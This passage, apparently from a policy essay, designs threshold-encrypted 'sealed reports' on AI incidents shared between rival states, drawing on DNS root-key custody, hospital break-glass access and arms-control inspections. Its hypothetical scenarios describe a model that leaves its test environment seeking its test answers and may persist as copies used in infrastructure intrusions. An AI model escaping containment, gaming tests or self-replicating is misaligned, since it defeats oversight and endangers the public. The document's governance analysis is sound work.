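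1. Take any report and suppose A's bloc refuses to open it. The largest group that could still open it consists of everybody outside A's bloc, here B1, B2, B3 and N. An extra consenting holder never makes an opening harder, so if any group without A can open the report, this one can.
2. If this group can open the report, B can override A's refusal with N's help, and A is not safe. If it can't, A is safe and B can't override.
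3. So A's safety and B's power to override are exact opposites. Every rule grants one of them and denies the other.
4. The same argument with the names exchanged applies to B's safety and A's power to override.
5. A symmetric rule treats the two blocs alike. Either both are safe and neither can override, or both can override and neither is safe.

An asymmetric rule could protect A and let it override B, but B would then have neither protection nor an override, and so no reason to sign. The proof doesn't depend on the number of shares, so no choice of numbers avoids the conflict. Separate rules for A's and B's reports don't help, because the same conflict arises for each report.

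The two governments therefore have to choose whether each country can veto the opening of its own reports. A veto is easier for both to accept, and Washington and Beijing would probably each insist on one at first. But it removes most of the reason for a sealed report. If country A's key holders can keep A's report closed, country B depends on A's goodwill, as it would if A had published only a fingerprint of the report. Sealed reports would still have some use, because A's government could open a report by one of its companies after the company had refused to or gone bankrupt.

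The proof still allows bargaining over how much neutral support an override should need. How long the holders may wait for an answer and what happens if none comes is a separate choice.

### More neutrals, heavier shares and mixed rules

A single neutral holder is a weak point for both sides. B can steal the neutral's share or pressure its government, and if the neutral's duty officer doesn't answer, nobody can override a refusal. If the two states instead accept three neutrals that answer to different governments, there are nine holders. With *k* at five, B's bloc then needs two of the three neutrals to open a report over A's refusal.

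States could also keep one neutral holder but give it two shares, for a total of eight shares among seven holders. With *k* at five, B's three shares and N's two are just enough to decrypt.

A third possibility is a mixed rule such as "two from each side", which requires two of A's three holders and two of B's three. Extra holders from one side can't make up for a shortage on the other. The toy key from the second section shows how to build this. The private key was 13, or 4 + 9. A's holders split the 4 among themselves with a threshold of two, and B's holders do the same with the 9. To open the sealed pair (93, 72), A's side computes 93⁴, which leaves 9 after division by 103, and B's side computes 93⁹, which leaves 14. Their product is 126, which leaves 23, the same mask as before. In practice, each side's holders would generate their part of the key jointly, so nobody would ever know the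 4, the 9 or the 13.

The next table gives B's chances of opening a report that A wants to keep closed. It assumes that the neutrals will help B openly but not secretly, and that B can reach each willing holder with probability 0.9. It also assumes that B can steal each share, or N's pair, with probability 0.05, and that all B's own holders join in the theft.

| Rule | B opens it over A's refusal | B opens it by theft |
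|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7, one neutral | 65.6% | 18.5% |
| 5 of 7, one neutral | Never | 1.4% |
| 5 of 8 shares, one neutral with two | 65.6% | 5.7% |
| 5 of 9, three neutrals | 88.6% | 3.3% |
| 6 of 9, three neutrals | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Two from each side | Never | 0.7% |

Five of nine is better than four of seven in both columns, so it looks like the rule to start from if the rivals are willing to allow overrides at all. The figures again assume that the keyholders are independent, and three neutrals that buy their security from the same American or Chinese supplier would count as one.

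Among the rules with a veto, "two from each side" is better than five of seven because it requires two shares from B's side to open B's report. Under five of seven, A's bloc and N need only one share from B's side, so a single bribed official could be enough.

Negotiators can misjudge a party's influence if they look only at its number of shares. In the original scheme, A and B have three shares each and N has one. If each bloc acts together, N's share never changes the outcome when *k* is five. When *k* is four, any two of the three can open a report, so N has as much influence as either state with a third of the shares. Similarly, the International Monetary Fund's most important decisions require 85% of the votes, so the United States, with about 16.5%, can block them alone.

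Designers can also combine rules, for instance "two from each side, or two from one side and all three neutrals". Cryptographers have known since the 1980s how to split a key for any rule under which extra consent never blocks a decryption that would otherwise be allowed. However, each alternative needs its own set of shares and gives a thief another combination to steal. Holders who have to follow the procedure in the middle of the night would be better off with a rule that only requires a fixed number of them to agree.

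### The internet's root key

The domain name system, which turns names such as example.org into network addresses, has used volunteer holders from many countries since 2010. Its operators sign the records so that computers can recognise forged answers, and all these signatures depend on one private key at the top. IANA, a part of ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates internet names, looks after this key.

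IANA keeps the whole key inside tamper-resistant devices at two sites, in California and Virginia. About four times a year, it signs the next quarter's keys in a ceremony that anyone can watch online. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven officers to activate a device. Each officer has a metal key to an on-site safe deposit box containing a smart card. The policy sets every card's PIN to 11223344, so the protection comes from the safes, the cameras and the people watching.

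Another seven volunteers keep shares of a key that unlocks the backups, and five would have to act if the devices at both sites failed. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists two of these seven under the United States and one each under China, the Czech Republic, Denmark, New Zealand, and Trinidad and Tobago. No holder may be affiliated with ICANN or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. American and Chinese engineers have thus shared custody of a key for sixteen years, although as private volunteers, and the key protects no secrets that their governments want.

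*Root KSK Management in 2020* (Davies, 2020), IANA's account of that year, describes two crises that tested the arrangement. On 11 February, the day before a ceremony in California, staff trying to replace the lock on a safe found that it would not open. A locksmith drilled for about 20 hours over two days. Meanwhile, IANA needed three officers who could stay. One of them recalled in *Drilling for the KSK* (APNIC, 2020) that the group held the ceremony on the Saturday evening, just in time for a postponed flight to Melbourne.

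The delay did no harm, because the signatures were for April to June. An emergency opening would have no such margin.

Then the pandemic closed borders. The April ceremony needed three officers, and those on the list lived in places such as Mauritius, Russia, Tanzania and Uruguay, according to The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* (2020). IANA considered drilling their boxes open. Instead, four of the seven officers sealed their metal keys in tamper-evident bags and sent them by courier to staff in Los Angeles, who stood in for the officers while they watched by video. The staff signed nine months of keys instead of three, in case nobody could travel later in the year.

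This kept the internet's signatures valid, but for one morning the organisation that the officers are supposed to check had all the metal keys it needed. Davies called spreading the roles around the world "basically your worst enemy" in such a recovery. The officers also cannot physically stop IANA, which keeps the boxes on its own premises and had already drilled out two when their holders resigned. IANA is held back by the large number of people watching.

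Publicity protects the root key well because IANA can replace the key if it discovers an intrusion. Davies wrote that the design guards mainly against undetected access. But once a rival has read a sealed report, the disclosure can't be reversed, so A and B should each keep their shares on their own territory, where the other can't physically break into the storage.

### Looking after a share

IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives* suggests that holders of the root key's recovery shares keep them in a safe deposit box at a local bank. Once a year, each holder sends IANA a photograph of the share with a secret phrase that IANA has chosen, to show that the photograph is new. Every five years, according to IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, holders travel to a ceremony to test or update the card that holds the share. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management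 Procedure* (2022) adds that each holder should name an emergency contact, and that a share counts as compromised if nobody can show who has had it.

A photograph of a key card shows that the card exists but not that it works. Holders of key shares for sealed reports could test their shares remotely. Every month, each holder would compute a partial decryption of a dummy report and attach the usual proof that it is correct. The other holders could then confirm within seconds that the share works.

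They could also respond faster. IANA expects to hold an emergency ceremony 48 to 72 hours after announcing it, mostly because people have to fly in with valid visas. Kacsmar and colleagues noted that an adversary can block any scheme that requires people to meet by keeping them on opposite sides of a border. Threshold decryption doesn't require a meeting, so the time depends on how quickly each holder can wake two officials and open a safe. IANA's practice of inviting a spare officer is also worth copying. *Key Ceremony Roles* calls for at least four officers at each ceremony, although three are enough. If each independently has a 90% chance of turning up, inviting a fourth raises the chance of having at least three from 72.9% to 94.8%.

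IANA starts planning a new split once more than one recovery share is lost. If decryption requires five of seven shares, losing three would make every report permanently unreadable, so holders should replace the whole set after the first loss.

Backups reduce that danger but make a breach more likely. In *There Is Always a Way Out! Destruction-Resistant Key Management*, Zhang, Song and colleagues point out that a single disaster can destroy every server that stores a share, citing the 2022 volcanic eruption that wrecked much of Tonga's information infrastructure. They also warn that extra copies of keys increase the risk of a breach. Suppose each of seven holders keeps a second copy in another building, and a thief has a 5% chance of getting each copy, independently of the others. The thief's chance of getting a given share rises from 5% to 9.75%, and the chance of getting at least five of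 the seven shares rises from 0.0006% to 0.016%, about 26 times as much.

Benaloh and colleagues describe another danger. If a volunteer loses a key, people will blame the organisers, so the organisers have a strong incentive to keep copies of everyone's keys. In a scheme between rivals, neither the state that hosts the secretariat nor the company that supplies the software should be able to copy the keys.

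A holder can split its share instead of copying it. N could divide its share among three of its officials with a threshold of two, and each official would compute part of N's partial decryption in the same way as the holders compute theirs. If N can reach each official with probability 0.9, it can act 97.2% of the time instead of 90%. If a thief gets each piece with probability 0.05, the chance of losing N's share is 0.7% instead of 5%. If all seven holders do this and four must agree, B's chance of opening a report over A's refusal rises from 65.6% to 89.3%, and its chance of opening one by theft falls from 18.5% to 2.9%.

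The three officials should work in different buildings and use different software, or one burglary will undo the advantage of splitting the share. They still have the same employer, so splitting it does not protect against an order from their superiors.

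## What triggers an opening

The holders of a sealed report have to decide whether someone needs it without knowing what is in it, whereas a doctor who overrides the lock on a patient's record can see the patient. The holders have the report's header, the public facts about the emergency and whatever evidence the victim shows them, but the information that would confirm whether the report is about this emergency is usually sealed. If they open the wrong report, they expose the depositor's secrets without helping the victim, and the depositor will probably put less in its next report.

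A rough calculation shows how sure the holders need to be that a report is about the emergency before they open it. Let *p* be the probability that it is, *v* the benefit to the victim if it is, and *s* the harm to the depositor from opening it. Opening the report does more good than harm if *p* × *v* is greater than *s*. If *v* is 40 and *s* is 10 for the whole report, *p* has to be above 25%. For the top layer, which identifies the models involved, *v* might be 20 and *s* might be 1, so *p* only has to be above 5%. A and B would never agree on these invented numbers, but any sensible rule has to give the holders some idea of *p* before they vote.

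The rules could recognise four kinds of trigger: a declaration by the affected state, a published test, a match between sealed reports, and a request by the depositor. Whichever trigger applies, at least *k* holders must still consent.

### A declaration by the affected state

Under the simplest rule, a state that has suffered serious harm declares an emergency and lists the reports it wants. A minister signs a statement of what happened, when, and why the government suspects an AI system. The affected state decides whether to open the reports, and the holders check only the paperwork.

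This is fast, and it covers emergencies that nobody foresaw. Preuveneers and Joosen (2014), in *Federated Privileged Identity Management for Break-the-Glass*, credit Povey with an early version of the argument that no organisation can write down every situation in which someone will need access. Strict rules therefore always leave a gap.

People may declare emergencies too easily, a problem hospitals have long experience with. Preuveneers and Joosen show a typical break-glass screen. It has the warning "You are about to override patient security!", boxes for a user name, a password and a reason, and a notice that the system will log everything that follows. The doctor fills in the boxes and gets the record without anyone else's approval.

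*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a hospital that relied heavily on overrides of its access controls. Staff used the overrides so often and so widely that the researchers no longer considered them exceptions. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* gives rounded figures from a Norwegian study in which staff had authorised themselves to open about half of 100,000 patient records, and about 45% of users had done so. The Norwegian guidance in *Fact sheet 14 Access control* requires an organisation to follow up each such access as a "nonconformity", which on those figures would mean some 50,000 cases.

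Much of this was probably not snooping. Staff also use the emergency procedure for routine work that the normal rules don't cover. In one of the Belgian cases in Preuveneers and Joosen, a family doctor treats a patient at an out-of-hours centre and goes off duty. To discuss the case later with the patient's own doctor, the first doctor has to use the emergency procedure to reread their own report.

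A Norwegian thesis, *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, simulated the auditing of access overrides and found that a large hospital could not feasibly check them all. Even checking a few per cent would be a very large job. According to *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011), the University of Michigan Health System collected more than 4 million access records in one week, and hospitals commonly looked into such records only after a complaint or when the patient was famous.

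The comparison with states is imperfect. There might be a handful of declarations a year, so N could examine every one. B can't open anything alone, and a declaration is a public act that may embarrass the government if it is wrong. Governments can also be too reluctant to act. Since 1997 the Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed any member to demand a short-notice inspection of another, but no member had done so by 2025.

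The Belgian doctor's problem still applies here, though. If B has no ordinary way to ask A about a suspicious login, it will be tempted to declare an emergency to get an answer. So the direct channel between the two governments has to handle small questions as well as large ones.

The agreement can also limit what a declaration opens. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026), a design for health records, restricts an emergency override to the smallest set of records whose labels fit the patient's apparent condition. Similarly, a declaration about a power failure might entitle the holders to open only the top layers of A's reports from the preceding month. The agreement could also require a state whose declaration opens an unrelated report to open one of its own in return. That would discourage states from using declarations to search through each other's reports, though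 it might also discourage a government that is honestly unsure.

### A published test

The two states could instead agree on a test in advance, such as fifty deaths or a million people losing electricity for six hours. Official statistics and the grid operator's records would supply the data, and N would certify the result. Nobody would have to trust B's judgement about what counts as an emergency.

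Existing laws contain such tests. The EU's AI Act counts deaths and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure as serious incidents if an AI system causes them directly or indirectly. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. But legislators wrote these rules for companies that know, or can find out, whether their own system was involved, and the holders don't know that. If the holders require proof that an AI system caused the harm, B may be unable to provide it until somebody has opened the report. If they consider only the harm, disasters unrelated to AI, such as hurricanes and failures of worn-out electrical transformers, will also pass the test.

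Suppose the two countries have forty large power failures a year, and an AI agent causes one of them, which a sealed report describes. If the test counts only harm, *p* is 1 in 40, or 2.5%, which is too low to justify opening even the top layer in the earlier calculation. Now suppose B's engineers have a tool that recognises automated intrusions and is right 90% of the time. It would raise an average of 0.9 true alarms a year, plus 3.9 false ones from the other thirty-nine failures. When it raises an alarm, *p* is 0.9 / 4.8, or about 19%, which would justify opening the top layer but not the whole report.

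Exact thresholds can be missed, or met late, in a serious emergency. In 2017 the World Bank issued pandemic bonds, which would release money to poor countries if an outbreak met published conditions. For Ebola, these included at least twenty deaths in a second country. The outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people, but nearly all of them died in that country, so the bonds paid nothing. COVID-19 did not meet its conditions until the end of March 2020, two months after the World Health Organization had declared an international emergency.

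A test for sealed reports would have similar gaps. B counts its own dead and might overstate the number in a crisis. A model that has copied itself onto thousands of machines but has not yet done any damage would not trigger an opening under any test based on harm, even though the information would be most useful then.

A test is better used to start the process without opening anything. *Privacy-Preserving Smart Surveillance with Cross-Dataset Violence Detection and Decentralized Evidence Governance* (Coşkun, Çolhak and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that works this way. When software detects violence in a camera feed, the system records the clip, immediately encrypts it with a new key, and splits the key among *n* reviewers. Nobody can watch the clip until *k* of them approve. By default, *k* is a strict majority, such as four of seven. Reviewers sign their votes and submit them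 through links that expire, and the system logs each step. After the vote, the system rebuilds the clip's key, which threshold decryption would avoid.

Their detector's error rate shows why an alarm should not disclose anything automatically. The best version was right 93.5% of the time on clips from the same three collections it was trained on. Versions trained on two collections were right only about 67% of the time on a third collection, where half the clips showed fights. If the recording is encrypted, a false alarm produces a file that nobody has watched.

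Coşkun and colleagues tested the detector but not the reviewers, so it remains unknown whether busy people would approve every request. If *k* reviewers approve, the designers regard the result as "a governance decision rather than a cryptographic failure". The same is true of sealed reports, so much depends on the evidence that the holders see before they vote.

### When two reports name the same thing

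Evidence is more convincing when two people recorded it separately. In 2012 the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed **information escrows** for people who would report harassment if they knew they were not the only one. An agent keeps each complaint sealed until an agreed number of people have named the same person, then passes the complaints on together, so nobody has to be the first to accuse.

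The American non-profit Callisto has offered students a version of this since 2015, with a threshold of two. Cryptographers later designed a matching system for Callisto that adapts Shamir's method. The accused person's identity determines a secret line, and each report contains one point on it. In a toy version that keeps only remainders after division by 17, one person's line might be 6 + 4*x*. Student 2 gets the value 14, and student 5 gets 9. The key is again the value at zero. The weights for these two points are 13 and 5, and 13 × 14 + 5 × 9 = 227, which leaves a remainder of 6. A student who reports the same person twice gets the same point again, so nobody can fake a match alone. A server must help produce each line, which stops an outsider from working through a list of names.

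In the secure allegation escrows that Venkat Arun and colleagues published in 2020, several independent parties jointly hold the complaints, and each complainant can choose a threshold. One person might agree to come forward as one of two complainants, and another only as one of five. Cashman lists these escrows among the working precedents for conditional public letters, whose signatures stay secret until enough people have signed.

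Cashman's design for such letters has two separate thresholds. The organisers may publish once they have *K* signatures, and *t* trustees must use their key shares to make the signatures readable. Before decrypting anything, at least *t* trustees sign a certificate that records the signature count and a fingerprint of the encrypted signatures. Holders of sealed reports could likewise certify which trigger has occurred and which report it covers before anyone computes a partial decryption.

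Cashman also has the organisers settle the rules, including any emergency rules, before anyone signs. A depositor could include a fingerprint of the current trigger rules in the header, so that if the holders later loosened the rules, they couldn't claim the depositor had agreed to the change.

Some people may sign in bad faith to push the letter over its threshold, then disown it. If signers need at least 200 real supporters for safety and up to 20 signatures may be false, Cashman's rule is to publish only at 220. Similarly, ten states with sealed reports could require three matching reports instead of the usual two if one state might plant a false report. A and B cannot do this because there are only two of them.

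A and B also have different motives from Callisto's users, who have all suffered harm and hope for a match. In the sealed-report scheme, B was harmed, but A's company caused the harm and may prefer that nobody connects its report to the event. A match should therefore only give the holders a reason to vote on opening the reports. If a match produced the key, as it does in Callisto, B could open A's report whenever it liked, because B knows what the intruder left on its machines and could file a matching report.

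### Comparing secret lists

To find a match, someone has to compare what A wrote with what B found, but neither wants to show its list to the other. *EXTRUST* (Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues, 2023) addresses the same problem for software flaws. Intelligence services collect undisclosed flaws to use in attacks. A flaw that two services both know is worth less to each, so they might be willing to have it repaired. But they would first have to find out which flaws they have in common without revealing the others.

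In the first prototype, each state described every flaw in a standard form that listed the type of weakness, the affected software and the name of the faulty function. The state then put a hash of the description in a shared ledger, where two equal hashes meant a match. The descriptions were too easy to guess, and a rival could test its guesses against its own copy of the ledger without anyone noticing. The rival could also copy another state's hash and resubmit it to create a false match.

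The second version uses *multi-party computation*, a method by which several computers jointly calculate a result from inputs that each of them keeps secret.

1. Each state enters its hashes and adds random ones until its list reaches an agreed length, so the others can't tell how many flaws it knows.
2. With each hash it enters two random codes. One stands for "only you have this" and the other for "someone else has it too".
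3. The computers compare all the lists together and release one of the two codes for each hash.
4. Everybody sees the codes, but only the state that entered them knows what they mean. It doesn't learn which other state has the flaw.

A test calculation sized for five states with up to 500 flaws each took about 31 minutes on five servers. The researchers estimated that two states would take four minutes. The secrets stay safe even if all but one of the participants cheat.

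A similar query could work on incident reports. When A's company deposits its report, it would also enter the technical traces the report contains: network addresses, the names of stolen accounts, and fingerprints of any programs its model left behind. It would include a proof that these came from the sealed form. After an attack, B would enter the traces from its own machines. The result would have to reveal more than in ExTRUST, since all the holders need to know which report matched. They might learn that the report of 12 May shares two of B's five traces and that A's other reports share none.

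Matching files should be more reliable than matching flaws, because a file has the same fingerprint on any machine, whereas Reinhold and colleagues left open whether two experts would describe the same flaw identically. Suppose a relevant report produces a match 80% of the time and an unrelated one 0.1% of the time. With forty power failures a year, as before, a match raises *p* from 2.5% to about 95%, and the lack of a match lowers it to about 0.5%.

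The second figure assumes that A is honest. A company could avoid a match by changing just one character of a fingerprint, and the proof would not expose this if the sealed form contained the same error. B would discover the change only after an opening. B can cheat too, by entering guesses to find out what A's reports are about. In ExTRUST a state can't withdraw an entry, so every guess stays on its list. The two states could also limit each query to perhaps twenty traces.

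ExTRUST's protection against a dishonest majority requires every participating computer to finish the calculation, so A could stop the query altogether. A different method would let any four of the seven holders run the query without the rest and check that they had the right report before opening it. This would add no risk for A, because those four could already open the report.

### A request from the depositor

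A depositor can release its own copy of the report key, so it needs to ask the holders to open the report only if it has lost that copy or wants them to witness the opening. A liquidator may also make the request if the depositor has gone bankrupt. The holders would check the signature and the signer's authority, and would have little else to decide.

Even so, a depositor could abuse this trigger. Suppose A has sealed ten reports about the same laboratory and asks the holders to open only the three that show it behaving well. Each is genuine and properly dated, but B will get a false impression of the laboratory. The rules could require a request to cover every report on the same model or from the same months. That would prevent the abuse, but it would also give A a reason not to make a request at all.

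The report may also contain other people's secrets. A's account of how its model entered a hospital in B describes the hospital's weak points, so B should have a chance to object before the text becomes public. Someone could also request an opening with the company's stolen signing key, or A's government could order the company to sign a request. A delay of a few hours and a telephone call to a known person would detect a stolen key but not a government order.

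In the Belgian procedure, patients may opt out of break-glass access in advance, but they are warned that doctors will then be unable to open the record in an emergency. A depositor could similarly mark a report, or only its bottom layer, to be opened only at the depositor's request. That might persuade a nervous company to write down more. But B would again depend on the company's goodwill, and the company would lose most of the credit for having sealed the report.

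### A power failure in State B

On the evening of 20 May, a storm crosses State B's coast. At 18:40 three substations shut down and two million people lose power. Lightning clearly hit one of the substations. At the other two, the control system recorded commands from the account of an engineer who was on holiday. The commands arrived seconds apart, which suggests that a program sent them, but it could have been one of the grid operator's own. State A has three recent sealed reports on file, from 3, 12 and 17 May. The only informative header, on the 12 May report, shows that a model left its test environment on 9 May. Decrypting a report takes four key holders, so State B's three holders need N to join them.

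At 21:00 B declares an emergency and asks for all three reports. N's duty officer can confirm the power failure from the news but cannot check its cause. If N is allowed to check only the paperwork, the top layers of all three reports could be open before midnight. At least two of the reports are probably unrelated to the power failure, and all three are unrelated if lightning caused all the damage.

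**Published test.** The agreed test is a million people without power for six hours, which B would meet at 00:40. Repair crews reconnect most homes at 00:20, so the holders are not allowed to act, even though somebody has been inside the control system. If the repairs had taken half an hour longer, B would have passed the test with or without an intruder.

B enters the name of the engineer's account, the address the commands came from, and the fingerprint of a small program on the control server. Only the account name matches the report of 12 May. The account is one person's login, so the match is hard to explain as chance. A match on a supplier's default account, such as "admin", would mean little because thousands of firms use the same name. N agrees to open only the top layer of the report. That layer shows that the model was looking for the answers to its test and that the company shut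 it down on 10 May.

An escaped model is now a more likely source of the stolen login than A's military. But the report doesn't show who used the login ten days after the shutdown. It could have been a surviving copy of the model, or a criminal who found the credentials where the model had left them. B now has good reason to ask for the second layer, which lists every account the model used.

**Depositor's request.** A's company could have looked up the login in its own copy of the report at 21:00 and asked for an opening, or released the key itself. The login was missing from the warning that A sent to B in May. If the company had left it out by mistake, it would lose little by coming forward at once, but if the omission was deliberate, the report would prove it and the company would have a strong reason not to answer.

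## Refusal, silence and deadlock in an emergency

At 06:00 on 21 May, the morning after the storm, somebody uses an employee's login to start switching off pumps at a water company in State B. B's engineers disable the account, and the intruder returns with another. B asks the holders to open the second layer of A's 12 May report, which contains the list of accounts. The threshold is four. B's three holders send their partial decryptions, but nothing arrives from N.

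N's duty officer may have read the request and refused it, or may never have seen it because the storm cut a cable or the officer missed the call. Or N may doubt that the agreed trigger has occurred, since the top layer showed that the company shut its model down on 10 May. B is one partial decryption short in all three cases, but they need different remedies. A reserve holder can stand in for an officer who hasn't seen the request, but if it can also stand in for one who refused, B no longer needs N's consent.

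The agreement should therefore require each holder to respond within thirty minutes with a signed yes, a signed no with a reason, or a signed request for particular evidence by a stated time. A holder that sends none of these would count as unreachable.

A government that wants to refuse without taking the blame can still have its holders not answer the telephone. If each holder is out of reach 10% of the time, the invented figure used so far, one missing holder proves little. But if A's three holders were independent, all three would be out of reach at once in only one emergency in a thousand. If none of them answers, probably either something has cut off the whole country or somebody has told them not to answer.

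### Why a state might refuse when opening would help it

Suppose *k* is five, so A's bloc alone can block an opening. B suspects A's armed forces of attacking its water supply. The report would show that the logins came from an accident at a company, and B would probably calm down. A would gain from the opening, but its government could have several reasons to refuse.

The officials who must decide may not know that the report helps them, because the company wrote it and A's holders can't read it. An official who has to approve the release of an unread text in the middle of the night will tend to assume the worst about its contents.

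The people who decide may also lose from disclosure even if their country gains. A's regulator and its national laboratory each hold a share. The regulator may have approved the test that went wrong, and the laboratory may have helped to build the model.

A may also refuse because it fears setting a precedent. If opening this report is worth 10 to A, but A expects three more requests to follow that each leave it 4 worse off, it loses 2 overall by agreeing. A may also suspect that B switched off its own pumps to get at the report. A government that has something its rival badly needs may ask for a concession in return, such as looser export controls on chips. By the time the two sides agree on terms, the accounts on the list may be of no use.

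N has its own reasons to hesitate. Consenting will offend A and refusing will offend B, but asking for more evidence will not greatly offend anyone.

B will draw conclusions from a refusal by A. Suppose B starts with a 30% suspicion that the intrusion was deliberate, and assumes that a guilty government would refuse 95% of the time and an innocent one 50% of the time, for the reasons above. The chance that A is guilty and refuses is 0.3 × 0.95, or 28.5%, and the chance that it is innocent and refuses is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%. After a refusal, B should put the chance of a deliberate attack at 28.5 / 63.5, or about 45%. If innocent governments refused only 10% of the time, the same refusal would raise it to about 80%.

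So a habit of consenting might sustain itself because refusing would look so bad, but a habit of refusing might also last because B would learn little from a refusal.

### Two treaties that count silence differently

Two arms-control treaties have rules for inspecting a country that may object. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. Under *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council's members vote against it within 12 hours. They may block it only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The council's discussions may not delay the inspectors.

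The *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1996), by contrast, allows an on-site inspection only if at least 30 council members vote for it within 96 hours of the request.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test-ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the council | 41 | 51 |
| Votes that decide | 31 against stop the inspection | 30 in favour start it |
| Effect of a member's silence | Helps the inspection | Hinders the inspection |
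| Deadline for the vote | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| Can the accuser or the accused vote? | No | No |
| Used so far? | Never | Never, because the treaty is not in force |

The test-ban treaty needs 44 named countries to ratify it. Nine have not, including the United States and China, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Russia is among the nine because it revoked its ratification in 2023.

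The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule favours an accuser about as much as such a rule can, but its members have never used it. On 14 April 2018, a week after a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma, a US-led coalition launched airstrikes on Syria. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have demanded an inspection instead.

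Members have preferred improvised missions to challenge inspections. *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), from the OPCW, which carries out the treaty, lists such missions in Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Some began with an invitation, as when Britain asked the OPCW to confirm which nerve agent had poisoned people in Salisbury in 2018. A challenge inspection is a public accusation, and the council must afterwards consider whether the accuser abused the right to demand one. If so, the council can consider making the accuser pay part of the cost. This probably explains some of the reluctance to demand one, and a state that wanted a rival's sealed report would face the same embarrassment.

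In threshold decryption, as under the test-ban rule, an absent member has the same effect as an opponent, whether or not the designers intend it. The thresholds are also similar, at four of seven (57%) and 30 of 51 (59%). Once the council approves an inspection, inspectors can carry it out without the members, but a report can't be opened until *k* members have used their shares.

The holders could imitate the Chemical Weapons Convention by automating consent. Each holder's machine would send its partial decryption 12 hours after a valid request unless an official had objected. If each machine works 99% of the time and N's officials don't object, B can open a report over A's refusal with probability 0.99⁴, or 96%. The probability was 65.6% when B had to reach officials at four institutions.

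But a machine that can use a share without people has to be online, which makes the share easier to steal. Clipper's designers accepted a similar trade to meet their two-hour goal. If the risk of theft doubles to 10% per share, B's chance of stealing the one share it lacks rises from 18.5% to 34.4%. A could also order its own machines switched off, but that would be an open refusal.

Neither treaty lets the accuser or the accused vote. In the scheme with seven holders, that rule would leave N to decide alone.

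### Reserve holders

A reserve holder, R, could act for a holder that doesn't answer. If R has a copy of N's share, B's chance of opening a report over A's refusal rises from 65.6% to 72.2%. At least one of N and R is available 99% of the time, but B still has to reach all three of its own holders.

Giving R a share of its own and keeping the threshold at four works better. R can then replace any silent holder, including one of B's, and the chance rises to 91.9%. The risk of theft rises equally in both versions, because a spy working for B now has five places to find the missing share. The spy's chance of success goes from 18.5% to 22.6%.

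R must answer to a government outside both blocs, so it is in effect a second neutral. Unlike the first, the rules let it act only after another holder has missed the deadline, and never to bypass a signed refusal. The cryptography can't enforce these limits because R's share works at any time.

B might also prefer R to N and make N miss the deadline, perhaps by flooding its network with traffic. Before stepping in, R should therefore try to reach N another way, such as through N's embassy. That might take an hour.

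### Consent in advance

A state may be more willing to agree to the opening of a sealed report before it has anything to hide. But the OPCW's experience suggests that the state's officials may then never complete the paperwork. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires members to tell the organisation in advance where inspectors may enter the country and which radio frequencies they may use, and to provide information on visas. OPCW figures show that by 31 May 2025, 51 of 193 members had not designated any points of entry, 107 had no radio frequencies on record, and 20 had supplied no usable information on visas.

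With sealed reports, holders can give a firmer kind of advance consent. A partial decryption works for only one sealed key, and a holder can compute it on the day the report arrives. When A's company deposited its report on 12 May, holder A1 could have computed its partial decryption for the top layer, attached the usual proof, and sent both to N, encrypted so only N could read them. N could have checked the proof the same day. If *k* is five, B's three holders, N, and A1's stored value are enough to open that layer, even if all of A's officials later refuse or can't be found.

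This replaces a promise with something N already has. The scheme could treat a deposit as complete only after N confirms that the stored value works, so the consent wouldn't depend on anyone being diligent later.

The disadvantage for A is that it can't take the value back. N is supposed to use it only in the agreed cases, such as a threat to life, but N and B could use it at any time. A has given up its veto over the top layer but kept it for the others. That seems reasonable, because the top layer contains little that helps a competitor.

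### A casting vote for the neutral

If A says the trigger has not occurred and B says it has, someone has to decide. When *k* is four, N already has the casting vote. When *k* is five, N could issue a ruling, but A's holders could ignore it unless N has a stored partial decryption to enforce it.

N will find a narrow question easier to answer than a broad one. A diplomat asked "Should we open this report?" may want to consult a minister. The agreement could instead set a probability for each layer, such as the previous section's 5% for the top layer and 25% for the whole report, and require N to consent whenever its technical staff estimate a higher chance of a connection with the emergency. The estimate would still be a guess, and both governments would dispute it afterwards, but N could say that it had only applied the rule.

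The burden could also change as evidence comes in. Under the test-ban treaty, an inspection needs 30 votes to start. Inspectors must send a progress report within 25 days, and the inspection then continues unless a majority of the council votes to stop it. Drilling, which is more intrusive, needs a majority in favour. A scheme for sealed reports could follow the same sequence. N would have to approve the top layer. If that layer supported the connection, N would have to approve the second unless it gave a reason for refusing within an hour. The bottom layer, with the network layout and the model's abilities, would need a new decision.

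None of this helps if N doesn't answer, so a neutral holder with a casting vote needs a reserve more than any other holder does.

### A threshold that falls with time

Another idea is to weaken refusals over time by lowering the number of holders who must agree, from five of the seven at first to four after 12 hours and three after 24. This looks like a compromise between A's wish for safety and B's wish for access.

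Suppose B declares an emergency at 06:00 and A refuses. B's three holders can't open the report that morning, and if N also refuses, they can't open it that evening either. At 06:00 the next day they can open it by themselves. Since B only has to wait a day, A has to treat the scheme as three-of-seven from the start.

Expecting the threshold to drop also undermines any bargaining before then. Suppose A offers B the top layer at 09:00, which is worth 20 to B. If the whole report would still be worth 30 to B a day later, B will reject the offer.

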